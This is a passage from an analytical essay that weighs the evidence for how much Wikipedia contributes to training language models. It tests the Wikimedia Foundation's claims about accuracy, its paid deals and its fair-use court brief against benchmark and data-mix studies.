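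### How the choice of test affects the result

Wikipedia looks more valuable on some tests than on others, partly because researchers built many question-answering tests from its articles. The effect depends on whether the test supplies the article. SQuAD, a reading test, asks questions about a Wikipedia passage it supplies. Brown and colleagues found that 94% of its examples shared a run of 13 words with GPT-3's training data. The model scored 68.4 on the remaining examples and 69.8 overall. On BoolQ, where 60% of the examples overlapped, it did slightly better on those that didn't. GPT-3 got little or no advantage from having seen a passage in training when the test also supplied it.

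The expected answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so when a model has to answer from memory, training on Wikipedia is much like studying the source of the answers. A higher score would reflect a real gain in knowledge, but it could overstate the benefit for questions that people answer from other sources.

Other tests favor web pages over Wikipedia. The 14 tests in Liu and colleagues' comparison mostly cover common sense, reading and school science, and none is a test of encyclopedic recall like Natural Questions. HellaSwag alone accounts for more than a quarter of the web-only model's lead over the model that used the Pile's weights. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which an encyclopedia doesn't supply. Unlearning Wikipedia left Llama 2's HellaSwag score unchanged. An experimenter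 could therefore find a large effect from Wikipedia, or none, by choosing the tests.

### Larger models and smaller languages

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for choosing a training mix, describes giving extra weight to Wikipedia as an early rule of thumb. It reports that mixes based on such rules are often not the best available, but that developers still start with simple rules because they require almost no resources to apply.

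The alternatives usually depend on small models, and Chen and colleagues warn that these only approximate how a large one will respond. Liu and colleagues found that million-parameter models almost perfectly predicted how data mixes would rank for billion-parameter models, but they ranked the mixes by error on web pages, which may not detect knowledge of obscure facts. Wikipedia might matter more to larger models than to the models in these experiments, because larger models can store more of those facts. Or it might matter less, because they usually train on far more web text, which repeats more of what Wikipedia contains.

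Most of this evidence is about English, which has more text outside Wikipedia than any other language. In a language with few websites, Wikipedia could make up much of the available text, and developers often give such languages extra weight. A common method raises each language's share of the text to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Chen and colleagues list *T* = 3.33 for two multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5. At that setting, in a hypothetical corpus that is 99% English and 1% another language, the smaller language would make up 20% of the training text. If half of that language's text came from Wikipedia, its Wikipedia edition would supply 10% of all the training text.

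Even if Wikipedia makes up a large share of the text in a small language, that doesn't prove it helps a model much. In *How Good Is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), Kushal Tatariya and colleagues found many one-line and duplicate articles in editions other than English. Removing low-quality articles before training didn't hurt the models' performance, especially in languages with little text. The experiment tested how much of an edition a model needs. To measure what the edition adds, a researcher would also have to train a model on only the language's other text.

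## What the Wikimedia Foundation claims, and how the claims hold up

The Foundation has argued for Wikipedia's importance in the age of AI since at least 2023, and its claims have become bolder. In *Wikipedia's value in the age of generative AI* (2023), Selena Deckelmann, then its chief product and technology officer, argued that an encyclopedia that an AI system wrote on its own would not be the same as Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's reliability comes from people who write, debate and curate its articles in public. Her argument is about how to produce a trustworthy encyclopedia, and it would hold even if nobody trained models on Wikipedia.

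On 10 November 2025 the Foundation published "In the AI era, Wikipedia has never been more valuable". In the main passage, quoted in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, the Foundation wrote that AI "cannot exist without the human effort that goes into building" open, nonprofit sources like Wikipedia. It also wrote that when developers leave Wikipedia out, the resulting answers are "significantly less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable".

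The Foundation names no study in that passage. A day later, eWeek repeated the second claim in *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* (2025) and put "Studies show" before it, but didn't name a study either. The Decoder quoted the passage in *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content* without asking for evidence. Someone who reads the claim in the press could easily take it for a research finding.

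### Payment, credit and the court brief

The Foundation used these claims to support its requests that AI companies credit Wikipedia and pay for heavy use through Wikimedia Enterprise. According to Techdirt, the service's first customers, in 2022, were Google and the Internet Archive. In January 2026, when Wikipedia turned 25, the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* notes that Amazon and Meta were existing partners whom the Foundation had not announced before.

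Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said AI companies should "chip in", and blamed their crawlers for a steep rise in server costs. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the Foundation was also slowing down some scrapers.

The customer list is poor evidence of how much training on Wikipedia improves a model, because the articles are free to use and the service's paid features matter mostly for retrieval.

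Wales's argument about costs doesn't depend on the training claims. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, report that bandwidth for downloading multimedia from Wikimedia's projects has risen 50% since January 2024, and that scrapers account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. The bandwidth figure covers images and video, so a company could cost the Foundation a lot of money even if the encyclopedia's text didn't improve its models.

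Khattar and Kostakis support payment but criticise the deals, which they call "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing-off of a shared resource for private gain. They object to terms that the Foundation negotiates with a few large firms without much oversight from the volunteers. They propose charging a levy on heavy AI use, capping the share of the budget that any one customer can supply, and earmarking some of the money for smaller language editions. They wrongly state that the Foundation began pursuing deals only after Wales's public appeal in November 2025. Google had already been a customer for three years by then.

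The Foundation asks for credit mainly to bring readers to Wikipedia. It argues that people who see where an answer came from may visit the site, and that some visitors become editors or donors. In October 2025 it reported a significant decline in human visits. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, it attributed the decline to chatbots trained on Wikipedia articles and to search engines that summarise them.

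*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that search engines supplied 48% of Wikipedia's human traffic in 2022 and 36% in 2025, and that a 22% drop in visits from Google accounts for almost all of the decline in human traffic. Some of these lost visitors probably read a summary on Google's results page, and others may have asked a chatbot instead of searching. The figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't show how much of the loss is due to models having trained on Wikipedia.

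In October 2026 the Foundation took a position on the law. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the main issue is whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, describes the brief that the Foundation submitted on 29 October in support of neither side. It takes three positions:

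- Training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use.
- Fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers was likely not.
- Copying a page from a website should not, by itself, count as a "use" under copyright law.

The Wikimedia Foundation asks AI companies to stop scraping because of the load on its servers, not because of copyright, so the third position doesn't conflict with that request.

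The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes a blog post in which the Foundation gave its reasons. The Foundation expects fewer of the AI tools that help projects like Wikipedia if fair use is too narrow. It also says that publishers may close off their sites if fair use is too broad, and editors would then lose the sources they cite. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Judge Sidney Stein accepted the brief on 6 November along with dozens of others but had not yet ruled on fair use.

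The brief affects the Foundation's request for credit. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need Wikipedia's licence to train on its articles, so the licence's credit condition doesn't apply. But a chatbot that copies passages from an article into its answer has to credit Wikipedia and keep the material under the same licence if retrieval isn't fair use. The Foundation's legal case for credit therefore depends on retrieval, while much of its public case is about training. Credit is also more practical for retrieval, because only retrieval leaves a record of the source.

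### Whether every model trains on Wikipedia

According to eWeek, the Foundation says that every AI model, no matter how advanced, depends on the work of human editors. Techdirt says that every AI company wants all of Wikipedia for training.

Most developers who publish their sources include Wikipedia, but the developers of GPT-2 and the web corpus RefinedWeb left out Wikipedia's site. A defender of the claim could reply that copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites probably ended up in the data anyway. That reply is less convincing for the language models that KL3M's developers trained on their corpus, which consists almost entirely of government documents.

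"Every" is therefore false if it means that every developer chooses to train on Wikipedia. If it means that some Wikipedia text reaches nearly every large model by some route, it is probably true, but nobody can check this for most commercial models. For example, in July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Willison (2026) writes that its training-data documentation contained "almost nothing of interest". Anyone can download and run Inkling, but the documentation doesn't show whether it was trained on Wikipedia.

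People who study the subject have the same difficulty. Vetter, Jiang and McDowell (2025) interviewed experts on Wikipedia and AI about how developers use the encyclopedia to train applications such as ChatGPT. One of the study's main findings was that Wikipedia's role in training is unclear. That doesn't show the role is small, but it does mean that a confident statement about all models, from the Foundation or anyone else, goes beyond what outsiders can know.

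### Whether it is the largest source

Published training mixes contradict accounts that describe Wikipedia as the largest source of training data. Wikipedia had the smallest weight of GPT-3's five sources, and its share of Olmo 3's main mix was far smaller. It is very unlikely to be the largest source in unpublished mixes either, because developers would have to repeat English Wikipedia hundreds of times for it to outweigh every other source in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

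The claim was true of BERT in 2018. Wikipedia also ranked second among the websites in C4, Google's filtered web corpus, so the claim might sound plausible to someone who compares individual sites instead of types of source. But even in C4, Wikipedia supplied only a tiny part of the text.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the Foundation's, which is that developers have often, but not always, weighted Wikipedia more heavily than its size alone would justify.

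### Whether leaving it out makes answers worse

The November 2025 claim has three parts, and they need different evidence.

Accuracy is the only part of the claim that researchers have measured directly, and the results depend on the test. Unlearning Wikipedia hurt Llama 2 badly on multilingual questions but not on common-sense ones, though this method may overstate Wikipedia's contribution. The RefinedWeb models did well without training on pages from Wikipedia's site. These results make it likely that a model trained without Wikipedia would do worse on obscure facts, especially those that appear nowhere else, but they don't support calling its answers "significantly less accurate" in general.

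The claim about diversity is harder to assess because the Foundation could mean diversity of languages, viewpoints or subjects. The experiments mostly scored models on whether their answers were correct, which doesn't measure diversity. The closest support is the multilingual result, which comes from a single model.

Verifiability has little to do with training, because a fact learned in pretraining comes without a source, whether the model learned it from Wikipedia or a blog. The claim makes more sense for retrieval, where a link to Wikipedia leads the reader to an article with references. How much that helps depends on which source a chatbot would use instead.

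Techdirt describes one possibility, which is that chatbots cite Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-generated encyclopedia. The Guardian found that ChatGPT had begun to do so on a range of subjects. Researchers who compared the two encyclopedias found that Grokipedia's articles were longer and had significantly fewer references per word, so a reader who follows a link to one has less to check the answer against. The Decoder adds that Grokipedia draws heavily on Wikipedia, so some of these answers may contain Wikipedia's content under another name. This one example supports the Foundation's point about verifiability, but it doesn't measure how chatbots perform without Wikipedia.

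### Whether AI could exist without it

The models built on RefinedWeb and KL3M are strong evidence against the claim that "AI cannot exist without Wikipedia", if it means that nobody can build a working language model without training on the encyclopedia. The Foundation's actual wording is broader and refers to the human effort behind "open and nonprofit information sources like Wikipedia", a category that could include Common Crawl, which is also the work of a nonprofit. Without any sources of that kind, developers would have had a much harder time. But in that reading Wikipedia is one contributor among many, and the statement doesn't specify its share of the credit.

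The claim also has a historical version. Early developers relied on Wikipedia for training text, tests and quality filters. Without it, the field might have developed more slowly, or researchers might have found substitutes, but there is no way to test which.

In a third version of the Foundation's argument, as eWeek describes it, AI systems would risk spreading misinformation without Wikipedia's constant human updates. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who call Wikimedia's projects a "foundational layer" of the world's knowledge infrastructure, similarly expect AI systems to get worse if that layer degrades, since the systems use it both for training and as a reference. This is plausible, but the existing experiments test the effect of leaving Wikipedia out of a training corpus, not the effect of volunteers ceasing to maintain it. Researchers could test part of the idea by training identical models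 on an old snapshot of Wikipedia and a current one. They would also have to allow for retrieval, because a chatbot can look up recent events elsewhere.

### Value without volume

The Foundation's strongest reply to the small percentages is that volume doesn't measure a source's value. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, makes this argument for the Wikimedia datasets it lists. It points out that the datasets cover more than 300 languages, often in text by native speakers, and that every article has an edit history and citations. A source with those qualities could matter far more than one would expect from its token count.

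The reply is fair, but its proponents still have to show that those qualities reach the model. Most corpus builders strip out the references, and plain article text has no edit history, so a typical model trains on prose that editors have checked without seeing evidence of the checking. The argument from languages is stronger, because developers have fewer substitutes for Wikipedia in languages with few other websites, although many of the smaller editions have little content.

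Wikipedia also matters more to developers who train only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, because they can't replace it with news articles or recent books. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors publish, reported on two groups that built such training datasets, one of them the French startup PleIAs. A count of pretraining tokens also leaves out other uses of Wikimedia content. Johnson and colleagues describe datasets made from it for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to complete particular tasks, and for evaluation.

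Brent Hecht and Nicholas Vincent studied how much Wikipedia links contribute to search results. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite their work for the finding that Wikipedia significantly improved the quality of Google's results, although its articles are a tiny part of the web. This is good evidence that a source's size can be a poor guide to its value. But the research is about looking pages up, so it supports the case for Wikipedia's value in retrieval more than in training.

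Tarkowski and Valdelli worry more about whether people will notice Wikipedia's contribution than about how large it is. They warn that Wikipedia is becoming a "dark commons", a shared resource that feeds commercial AI systems while readers no longer see it. Tarkowski works for Open Future, a think tank, and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation that commissioned the paper, so the paper is more a statement of the movement's concerns than an independent assessment. They want Wikimedia to negotiate terms for credit and support, and to help build public AI systems, because Wikimedia could never enforce the arrangement with Google that once brought it readers and donors.

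They also acknowledge that Wikipedia depends on the journalism, scientific research and heritage collections its editors summarise, and argue that AI is weakening the institutions that produce them. If depending on Wikipedia is a reason for AI companies to pay Wikimedia, it is also a reason for them to pay the newspapers and journals that Wikipedia cites, and an Enterprise subscription doesn't pay those publications.
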